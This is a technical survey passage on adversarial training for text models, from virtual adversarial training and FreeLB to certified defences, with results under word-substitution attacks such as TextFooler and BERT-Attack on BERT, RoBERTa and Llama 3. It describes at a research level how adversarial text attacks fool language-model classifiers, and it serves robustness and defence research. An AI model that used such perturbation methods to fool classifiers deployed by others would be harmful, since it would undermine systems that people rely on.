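A single gradient step cannot find $r_{\mathrm{v}}$, because the divergence is at its minimum when $r = 0$, so its gradient there is zero. Near that point, the divergence is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and it grows fastest along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. For an average review, $H$ would have more than three billion entries. To avoid computing $H$, the method uses power iteration, which multiplies a random vector $d$ by $H$ and so stretches it most along that eigenvector. If $H$ stretches one direction by 10 and another by 1, one multiplication brings a vector halfway between them to within 6 degrees of the first.

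The gradient of the divergence at a small random displacement $d$ is approximately $Hd$, so one round of backpropagation multiplies $d$ by $H$. Miyato and colleagues did this once and scaled the result to length $\epsilon$. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), which covers the method for images, estimates that it takes no more than three times as much computation as ordinary training.

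With only two labels, one multiplication is enough. A small perturbation can only move probability from one label to the other, so to this approximation $H$ has only one direction along which the output changes. That direction is parallel to the ordinary gradient, so on film reviews the virtual perturbation points either the same way as the adversarial one or the opposite way. Its main advantage there is that it also works on reviews without labels.

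### What happened to the error rate

Miyato and colleagues compared both methods with random noise on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews.

| Training | Reviews perturbed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 7.39% |
| Random noise | labelled | 7.20% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

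The error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91%, or 370 fewer mistakes. With that, a fairly simple LSTM about matched the best published result, 5.94%, which came from a more complicated model. Combining the two methods gave an error rate of 6.09%.

Training with noise improved results about a sixth as much as adversarial training on labelled reviews, and about two fifths as much as virtual adversarial training when both could use unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues gave a geometric reason. To a first approximation, a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by $r \cdot g$, which depends on the angle between $r$ and the gradient $g$. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. An average IMDB review is represented by 239 × 256, or about 61,000, numbers, so the cosine is about 1/250. Noise therefore changes the loss only about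 1/250 as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss. As a result, training on noise mostly makes the network resistant to perturbations that already had little effect on it.

The gains on other datasets were smaller. Virtual adversarial training cut the error from 6.24% to 5.54% on Amazon product reviews, from 7.40% to 7.05% on news topics, and from 0.90% to 0.76% on DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages into categories.

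On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, the virtual penalty alone made the classifier worse. The error was 17.9% with ordinary training, 16.8% with adversarial training and 19.1% with the virtual penalty. Combining adversarial training with the virtual penalty gave the lowest error, 16.6%. The dataset has only about 9,600 labelled training snippets, averaging 20 words, and Miyato and colleagues had added 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. They suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on labelled text. This is plausible, because a network that gives every text the same answer has a virtual penalty of zero, and only the loss on labelled text penalizes that solution.

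Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, found more evidence for this suspicion. On IMDB, their model's error stopped falling once they used about as many unlabelled reviews as labelled ones, and rose sharply when they added more.

Sachan and colleagues also started from a stronger baseline. With careful training and no perturbations, their LSTM reached an error of 6.43%. On labelled reviews alone, adversarial training lowered this to 5.96% and virtual adversarial training to 5.98%, as one would expect if both perturb a review along the same line. With unlabelled reviews as well, virtual adversarial training reached 5.52%, and adding the adversarial loss and a penalty on uncertain answers lowered the error to 4.32%. The unlabelled reviews included the test reviews without their labels, so 4.32%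 may somewhat understate the error on new reviews. The full method took about 15 hours to train, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training. The researchers left out the normalisation of embeddings because it lowered accuracy in their first trials.

### How "good" moved away from "bad"

Miyato and colleagues also looked at how the training affected the embeddings. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" tend to start out with similar embeddings. Ordinary training did little to separate these two words, leaving "bad" as the third-nearest neighbour of "good", and "good" as the fourth-nearest of "bad". Adding random noise during training left them almost as close.

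"Bad" was only the 19th-nearest neighbour of "good" after adversarial training, and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. "Good" fell to 36th among the neighbours of "bad" with both methods. The cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.36 to 0.46. Both methods penalise a network if a small shift in its embeddings changes the answer. If two words that call for opposite answers lie close together, the answer has to change within a short distance, and moving the words apart can avoid the penalty.

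### FreeLB and the unused gradients

By 2019, most researchers fine-tuned a transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa instead of training a classifier from scratch. The transformer had already learned from a large amount of text, and fine-tuning trained it briefly on examples of the task. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) added perturbations to fine-tuning. It started from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with a list of embeddings $X$ in place of an image. Training then minimises the loss $L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)$ for the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the norm ball, where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$.

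Searching for that perturbation with $K$ steps of PGD takes $K$ forward and backward passes before the weights change at all, which is expensive for a large model. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also give the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training throws these gradients away, and FreeLB uses them. It starts from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and does two things in each step:

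$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}), y\big)$$

$$\delta_t = \Pi\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|}\right)$$

The first line adds to a running average of the weight gradients, and the second makes the perturbation more harmful. After $K$ steps, FreeLB updates the weights once with $G_K$. The model thus learns from $K$ versions of each text, from randomly perturbed to most harmful, as if the batch were $K$ times as large. Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps. FreeAT, an earlier shortcut for images, updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation is computed for weights that have since changed.

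FreeLB improved overall test scores on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The score for BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. The score for RoBERTa-large, with an ensemble of seven models for each task, rose from 88.5 to 88.8. The next table gives development-set scores for single RoBERTa-large models. The FreeLB scores are medians of five runs.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB |
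|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with a neutral option) | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 |

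The largest gains came on tasks with small datasets, where the scores are also least certain. RTE's development set has fewer than 300 sentence pairs, so a gain of 2.5 points amounts to about seven more correct answers, and RTE scores varied by more than a point between runs. On MRPC, another task with a small training set, FreeLB lowered BERT-base's test score from 88.9 to 88.1.

FreeLB also depends on how it handles dropout, which switches off a random part of the network in each pass during fine-tuning. If that part changes between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. Switching off the same part for all $K$ steps raised the CoLA score from 69.3 to 71.1, about half of FreeLB's total gain on that task.

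### Penalising changes in the output

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) returned to the virtual penalty. It kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a penalty on the largest change in output that a perturbation could cause, measured by the KL divergence in both directions. Each number in an embedding could change by at most 0.00001. BERT-base has 768 numbers per token, so a token's embedding moves a distance of at most about 0.0003.

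The second part of SMART involves no perturbation. It penalises the difference between the model's current outputs on clean text and the outputs it would give with a running average of its earlier weights, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can quickly overwrite what a model learned from billions of words. Jiang and colleagues call this Bregman proximal point optimisation. They then tested SMART on BERT-base with one part removed at a time.

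| Fine-tuning of BERT-base | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| SMART, both parts | 71.2% | 85.6% |
| Without the perturbation penalty | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Without the penalty on changed outputs | 71.2% | 85.4% |

SMART both perturbs embeddings and holds the model close to its recent outputs. It raised accuracy on RTE, a small task, by 7.7 points, and either part alone gave nearly all of that gain. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the gain was smaller and came mostly from the perturbations. With RoBERTa-large, SMART beat FreeLB's published scores on six of eight tasks.

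Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced a method called ALUM in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. It applies the virtual penalty before fine-tuning, while BERT is still learning to fill in hidden words. The virtual form suits this stage because more than one word often fits the gap. If the hidden word is "film", "movie" may fit just as well, so a perturbation that makes the model predict "movie" does not reveal a mistake. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty ten times as much weight in this stage as in fine-tuning.

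To save time, they trained BERT-base normally for 500,000 steps before using ALUM for another 500,000. Perturbed steps are slower, so they also trained a comparison model normally for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. They then fine-tuned all the models normally. The SQuAD scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Pretraining of BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI accuracy |
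|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% |

Nearly half of the gain on SQuAD 1.1 came from the extra computing time, so comparing ALUM with only the first row would overstate the effect of the perturbations. The rest of the gain seems to come from ALUM. ALUM also helped RoBERTa-large, whose MNLI score rose only from 90.2% to 90.3% with 100,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining but reached 90.9% with ALUM.

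### Why image models often lose accuracy

Researchers working on images had come to expect the opposite. Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 10% on unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and up to 15% on those from ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers choose the size of the perturbation, $\epsilon$. In work on image robustness, researchers set $\epsilon$ to match the attack that the model should withstand, such as 8/255 of the pixel range, and accept the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images. Miyato and colleagues instead chose the $\epsilon$ that gave the best accuracy on held-out clean text, and Zhu and colleagues tuned theirs for each task. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, so tuning $\epsilon$ this way should rarely produce a model much worse than the baseline.

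Small perturbations can help image classifiers too. *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports better accuracy on unaltered images, including the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers when most of the training images had no labels. The effect on accuracy therefore depends at least partly on whether the perturbations are small and tuned for accuracy or larger and meant to stop an attacker, and only partly on whether the data is text or images.

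Liu and colleagues suggested two other explanations but tested neither. The first is that the conflict between robustness and accuracy arises from training on labelled data, and that unlabelled text removes it. This may be true of ALUM, but FreeLB and the adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues improved accuracy by perturbing only labelled examples. The second is that perturbed embeddings stay closer to natural inputs than perturbed pixels do, which is hard to reconcile with a perturbed embedding matching no word.

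The gaps between words may help. In the four-word model, moving the boundary into the empty space between "decent" and "dull" caused no errors, because no real review lies there. A network can give the same answer throughout a small ball around each word without getting any real text wrong. But the gaps can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers lose accuracy when they train on perturbations of 8/255, which don't turn one object into another either.

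The best-supported explanation is that the perturbations reduce overfitting, so the model learns less about the accidental details of its training examples. Large pretrained models overfit easily on a few thousand examples, and the gains from FreeLB and SMART were largest on such tasks. SMART's results on RTE also support this explanation, since a penalty without any perturbation worked almost as well.

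A smoother model is not always more accurate. Zhu and colleagues measured how much a perturbation could raise the loss on MRPC sentences, and the median increase was almost two thirds smaller for the FreeLB model than for the ordinary model. But the FreeLB model scored slightly lower on the task, 91.2 against 91.7.

### Random noise after all

If the benefit comes from less overfitting, the search for the worst direction may be unnecessary. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed it from SMART. Their method, R3F, adds random noise $z$ to the embeddings and penalises the change in output:

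$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(x+z)\big]$$

$\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Compared with a step of ordinary fine-tuning, a step of R3F takes about a third more computation, and a step of FreeLB or SMART takes at least twice as much. With RoBERTa-large, R3F matched SMART's 91.1% on MNLI, and on CoLA it scored 71.2, compared with 70.6 for SMART and 71.1 for FreeLB. The R3F scores are the best of ten runs and FreeLB's are medians of five, so R3F's lead over FreeLB on CoLA means little. Still, noise did about as well as a gradient search. A later study of fine-tuning, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), used R3F as a baseline and left out FreeLB and SMART because R3F had outperformed them.

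The formula is almost the same as that of the noise control on IMDB, which achieved only two fifths of the gain of virtual adversarial training. The difference in results may come from the models. Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages a pretrained model's general knowledge, an effect they call representational collapse. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained one simple layer on top for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six, and R3F or a close variant gave the best. The exact direction of the perturbation may matter less if the aim is to preserve general knowledge.

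Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, dropped the penalty as well. They worked on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of requests and good answers so that it learns to respond helpfully. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers per embedding, NEFTune draws a random number between -1 and 1 for each entry, scales all of them, and trains with the usual loss:

$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u, \qquad u_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

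The scaling comes from FreeLB's random starting point and gives the noise a total length of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, however long the text is. Jain and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 15. When they rounded the noisy embeddings of 5,200 training examples at these levels, no token changed.

They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, won 29.8% of these comparisons after ordinary training on the Alpaca dataset and 64.7% after training with noise. On three other training datasets, noise raised the win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the noise improved the way the models answered more than their knowledge.

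Much of the improvement may have come from longer answers. With noise added in training, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. Jain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of the noise itself, using the earlier LLaMA-1 model.

| LLaMA-1-7B trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
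| Ordinary training | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary training, forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Ordinary training, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Forcing the model to keep writing added little, which suggests that padding alone is not enough to win comparisons. Asking for a longer answer closed more than half of the gap, even though those answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. The comparison does not show how a model would do if it wrote equally long answers without being asked to. The researchers also judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, preferring NEFTune's in 88 and calling 22 a draw. They had picked the noise level that scored best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as the judge, which may have inflated the gains somewhat.

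In one direct comparison, random noise worked better than adversarial perturbations. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-1 won 62.3% of comparisons after ordinary training on a dataset of more complex instructions, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. Miyato and colleagues had called noise a far weaker regulariser than adversarial perturbations. Their geometric argument still holds, because random noise barely raises the loss in a space with so many dimensions, but NEFTune may work without raising it. Its models fitted their training answers less closely, reproduced less of the exact wording, and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. Jain and colleagues hypothesised that adding a little noise to every training example may be enough to discourage memorisation, but wrote that they had no conclusive explanation of why NEFTune works.

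## Does training on perturbed embeddings protect against real text attacks?

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted FreeLB to improve accuracy, but they also gave a reason to expect it to protect against attacks. They called its adversary "strictly stronger than a more conventional text-based adversary", because it can change embeddings in ways that no change to the text can. If they were right, a model that withstands FreeLB's perturbations should also withstand swapped words and misspellings.

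The original studies of training on perturbed embeddings tested their models only against further embedding perturbations, not against altered text. When other researchers attacked such models with real words, the protection was usually partial and sometimes missing.

### Which texts the norm ball contains

An adversary that can do some things no text can do may still be unable to do everything that text can. Let $T(x)$ be the set of texts an attacker may write in place of $x$, $E(x')$ the embeddings of a text $x'$, and $B(x)$ the region in which the trainer looks for perturbations. The claim holds if the region contains every one of those texts:

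$$E(x') \in B(x)\ \text{ for all } x' \in T(x) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \max_{x' \in T(x)} L\big(E(x'), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{e \in B(x)} L(e, y)$$

A low worst-case loss in the region then guarantees a low loss on every text the attacker can write. The guarantee doesn't cover texts outside the region. It also depends on finding the true worst case, but FreeLB searches for it with two or three gradient steps, and only around the training texts.

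FreeLB's norm ball limits the change to the whole text at once. If an attacker replaces several words and the $i$-th replacement moves its embedding by a distance $d_i$, the ball contains the new text only if

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2} \;\le\; \epsilon$$

Even one word replacement can exceed this limit. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared the distances between words and their substitutes with a radius of 0.5, which it describes as normal for adversarial training. The distances were much larger than that, and they varied between word pairs, which makes it hard to choose a radius in advance.

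Suppose the four-word model has a fifth word, "tolerable", at (-0.2, 1), which readers take as mild praise. It lies 1.2 from "decent", twice the largest perturbation used in training, 0.6. That training moved the boundary between the labels to zero, so the point (0.4, 1) now gets a positive label. But "tolerable" scores -0.2, so an attacker who replaces "decent" with it still gets a negative label.

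A radius of 1.2 would include "tolerable". A radius of 2 would also include "dull", and the model would then be trained to give a positive label to a plainly negative word. A round ball includes words based only on their distance, whether they are synonyms or opposites.

### Training on real edits

In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained three versions of their character-level news classifier: one on HotFlip's edits, one on embeddings perturbed with Miyato and colleagues' method, and one on random character changes. They then attacked each version with HotFlip.

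| Training | Error on clean text | Success rate of HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection, but training on real edits gave almost three times as much and also improved accuracy on clean text. Even against the model trained on real edits, the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. To save time in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per text and made all the best flips at once, changing 20% of the characters. The test attack used beam search, and they attributed the model's remaining failures mainly to this attack being stronger than the one used in training.

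The comparison favours training on flips, because the attacker used the same kind of edit. Training on real adversarial texts does not always help, even against the attack that produced them. Formento and colleagues used TextFooler, the synonym attack, to alter a tenth of a set of short film reviews, then added the altered reviews to BERT's training data. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 11.8% after this training, compared with 13.8% after ordinary training.

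### FreeLB without the norm bound

By 2021 researchers had proposed many defences but had tested them under different rules. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested about a dozen of them under one set of rules. On AG News, an attack could replace at most 30% of the words in a story and choose from at most 50 substitutes per word. It also had to keep a sentence similarity score of at least 0.84 and stay within a query limit. On IMDB, whose reviews are longer, an attack could replace at most 10% of the words.

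Their version of FreeLB, called FreeLB++, leaves out the projection that returns the perturbation to the norm ball. If each step has length $\alpha$, $t$ steps can move the perturbation by at most about $t\alpha$, so the number of steps now sets the size of the region the perturbation can reach. FreeLB++ took 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

| Training of BERT | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
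|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| With adversarial texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Under attack by TextFooler, FreeLB raised accuracy on AG News by 12.5 points and FreeLB++ by 32.4, and neither reduced accuracy on clean stories. This is the best evidence that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against real text attacks, but TextFooler still succeeded against the FreeLB++ model on nearly half of the stories.

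Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB on AG News. The 2.1-point gap could be chance, since Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 stories. But accuracy under BERT-Attack also fell slightly in a separate test, from 43.6% to 42.5%, when they raised FreeLB's radius from 0.01 to 1. The same change raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%. One possible reason is that BERT-Attack uses substitutes proposed by a language model, which may lie in different directions from TextFooler's synonyms. This can't be the full explanation, because on IMDB the larger region nearly doubled accuracy under BERT-Attack.

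More steps help only up to a point. With FreeLB++, accuracy on clean text peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and each fell after its peak. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples become too unlike the originals. Formento and colleagues showed how this can happen when they took about 30 large steps from a news story and converted the result back to tokens. "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" became "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". Training still uses the original label for such input, although the words that justified it may be gone, just as a radius of 2 would label "dull" as praise.

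FreeLB++ did much worse when Formento and colleagues tested it on short film reviews. With BERT, it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 13.8% to 16.4%, made no difference under BERT-Attack, and lowered clean accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2%. With RoBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 20.0%. Training BERT this way took almost 13 times as long as ordinary training.

Their own method, SemRoDe, starts from real adversarial texts and penalises the difference between the model's internal vectors for clean texts, $h$, and for altered ones, $h'$:

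$$L_{\mathrm{clean}} + \lambda\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(h')]\,\big\|^2$$

Here $\varphi$ is a fixed transformation of the vectors. The penalty compares averages over many texts, so it doesn't require each altered text to match its original. After training on TextFooler's edits, BERT's accuracy was 39.0% under TextFooler and 44.6% under BERT-Attack, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean reviews. These figures come from single training runs and 500 attacked reviews. Accuracy dropped considerably when the attacker searched for replacements in a different way.

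Formento and colleagues do not expect SemRoDe to resist perturbed embeddings that match no text, because the model never trained on any. A model can therefore become more robust to real words without becoming robust to all the embeddings around them.

### A short step and more training

The region may not need to be large. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, used a single gradient step of length 0.2. In over 90% of the dimensions, this step had the same sign as a perturbation found with several steps, so they judged the extra steps redundant. Their method, FAT, starts each text's perturbation in the direction of that text's perturbation from the previous pass through the data.

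PGD with five steps needs six backward passes per text, including one for the weights, while FAT needs two. FAT can make 30 passes through the data in the time PGD takes to make 10. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 20.5% after ordinary training, 37.2% with PGD and 62.3% with FAT. On IMDB, the figures were 24.5%, 26.3% and 70.8%. Robustness was highest at a step length of 0.2 and fell clearly at larger values.

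A region of that size probably contains few, if any, of the attacker's texts, so covering those texts cannot explain the gains. The region would have to contain them to guarantee protection, but a model whose output changes slowly near the original text may also change slowly further away. Some of FAT's lead may come from longer training, because the figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper and the comparison did not include an ordinary model trained for 30 passes.

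Yang and colleagues also attacked the models with GBDA, and accuracy under this attack on AG News rose from 0.4% to 26.5%. This test may be too easy, because one defended model in the *TextGrad* experiments resisted GBDA but failed against attacks using real words.

### Boxes and hulls built from synonyms

A trainer who knows which substitutes an attacker may use can build a region around exactly those words. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in 2019, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, by applying a technique called interval bound propagation to text. For a word with a set $S$ of permitted substitutes, including the word itself, the method takes the smallest and largest value of each number $k$ in their embeddings:

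$$l_k = \min_{w \in S} e_{w,k}, \qquad u_k = \max_{w \in S} e_{w,k}$$

These ranges form a box that contains every permitted word. The method then computes how far the output of each layer can vary. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$ becomes a box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function only has to be applied to the two ends of each range. The last layer gives a lowest and a highest possible score for every label. If the lowest score for the correct label exceeds the highest score for every other label, no combination of permitted substitutes can change the answer.

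This is a proof, or certificate, for one text. An average AG News story has 44 words, and with eight substitutes for each word there are about $10^{42}$ versions of it. Interval bound propagation covers them all in a single calculation. Training with it minimises the highest loss that the ranges allow. The certificate covers any number of replacements from the list, but not words outside the list, insertions or deletions.

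ASCC, from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, and Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) train on the convex hull of the synonyms instead of a box. Neither method certifies robustness, so researchers have to measure it with attacks.

Interval bound propagation can greatly reduce clean accuracy. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that it lowered the clean accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%, and that of an LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, from 74.7% to 54.3%. Its ranges are also harder to compute for large networks. The hull methods reduce accuracy less. In the tests by Li and colleagues, BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 90.4% with DNE and 87.8% with ASCC.

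### Failing in the region but safe on every word

A model can label every permitted word correctly and still mislabel another point in the region. Suppose a network scores each word in the four-word model by adding the two numbers of its embedding and subtracting 1.5. It labels all four words correctly, and it gives both "decent", at (1, 1), and "good", at (2, 0), a score of 0.5. If these two are each other's only permitted substitutes, no attack can succeed.

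The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first number and from 0 to 1 in the second, so it includes the corner (1, 0), where the score is -0.5 and the label is negative. Interval bound propagation therefore cannot certify the review, even though no word lies at that corner.

The convex hull of the two words is the line between them, and the score is 0.5 everywhere on it, so the hull causes no false alarm here. But with a curved score, a hull can contain the same kind of failure, such as the even mixture of "decent" and "dull" described earlier.

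In a deep network, false alarms can increase with each layer because the method keeps a separate range for each number without recording which values can occur together. It therefore allows for combinations that no input produces. A certificate is still valid when the region is too large, but a failure to certify may mean only that the region was too large. Training against such a region also lowers the network's accuracy, because the network has to account for inputs that nobody can write.

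When only a few words are replaced, a computer can test the real substitutions directly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that if the number of replaced words is fixed, the number of texts to test grows only polynomially with length. A 44-word story with eight substitutes per word has 60,544 versions with exactly two words replaced, which a computer can easily test. With exactly four replaced, there are about 556 million.

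They also estimated what share of all permitted versions a model gets right, by testing a random sample. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the sample needs

$$N > \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

texts. For a margin of 5 points and a probability of 95%, that is 738 texts, however many versions exist. An attack on BERT succeeded on more than 89% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of reviews, random substitutions left the answer correct at least nine times in ten. Adversarial texts were easy to find with a search but made up a small share of the possible texts. This may be why a model that fails under attack can still cope well with accidental changes in wording.

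### When the attacker uses another list

Most synonym-based defences assume that the trainer knows the attacker's list of synonyms. Li and colleagues tested defences with and without this knowledge. The attacker chose synonyms using counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. The trainer used either the same list or one built from ordinary GloVe embeddings. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News.

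| Defence | TextFooler, same list | TextFooler, other list | TextBugger, same list | TextBugger, other list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |

Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, so DNE's gain over undefended BERT fell from 25.8 points to 9.6 when the synonym list changed, and ASCC's fell from 19.9 to 9.1. FreeLB, which uses no synonym list, reached 31.6%. The hull methods lost their advantage over a plain norm ball when the trainer did not know which synonyms the attacker would use.

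Such mismatches are likely in practice. Formento and colleagues compared the substitutes that four common sources propose for the same word. Counter-fitted embeddings and the dictionary WordNet shared on average 1.6% of their combined suggestions. The overlap with counter-fitted embeddings was 3.6% for a masked language model and 10.4% for GloVe. A certificate for one list remains true when the attacker uses another, but it may cover few of the texts the attacker tries.

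SAFER, the third defence in the table, makes many copies of a text with random synonym swaps and combines the model's answers. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the scores for each label and 78.6% when it counted one vote per copy. TextFooler keeps a replacement if it lowers the score of the correct label, but with voting, a replacement often leaves that score unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to this, and recommend averaging for fair comparisons.

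### Certified bounds in 2026

Bouri and colleagues try to get a guarantee by limiting how quickly a network's output can change. Let $M_{ij}$ be an upper limit on the slope of output $i$ with respect to input number $j$, and $T_{ijk}$ an upper limit on how fast that slope changes with input number $k$. For a perturbation $\delta$, they prove that

$$\big|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\big| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

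Training adds a penalty on the sizes of $M$ and $T$. An earlier method, GBM (growth bound matrices), penalises only $M$. The inequality is correct, but the second sum can only loosen the guarantee, because $M$ already limits the slope everywhere in the input region and so the first sum is a valid bound by itself. Any advantage of the new penalty has to come from its effect on training.

The table shows results for convolutional networks, attacked with a search method called particle swarm optimisation.

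| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| Interval bound propagation | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 58.5% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% |

The 90.7% was measured under one attack, so a better attack could lower it, although Bouri and colleagues call it certified robust accuracy. Unlike most researchers, they also calculate accuracy under attack using only the texts that the model had classified correctly beforehand, so S-GBT can score higher under attack than on clean text.

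Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack across all test texts. On Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT would get 57% right and GBM 49%. On IMDB, GBM would do better, with 76% against 73%, because S-GBT loses so much clean accuracy. With an LSTM on IMDB, S-GBT would do better, with 82% against 76%. The experiments covered only small convolutional networks and LSTMs, so they don't show whether the method would work on a transformer.

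### FreeLB on Llama 3 8B

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB as a baseline for a much larger model, Llama 3 8B. They trained the model with three steps and a radius between 0.15 and 0.6, then attacked it with misspellings and synonyms. The tasks were checking facts (FEVER) and answering three kinds of questions: questions about social situations (SIQA), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and five-choice commonsense questions (CSQA).

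| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, FreeLB | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |
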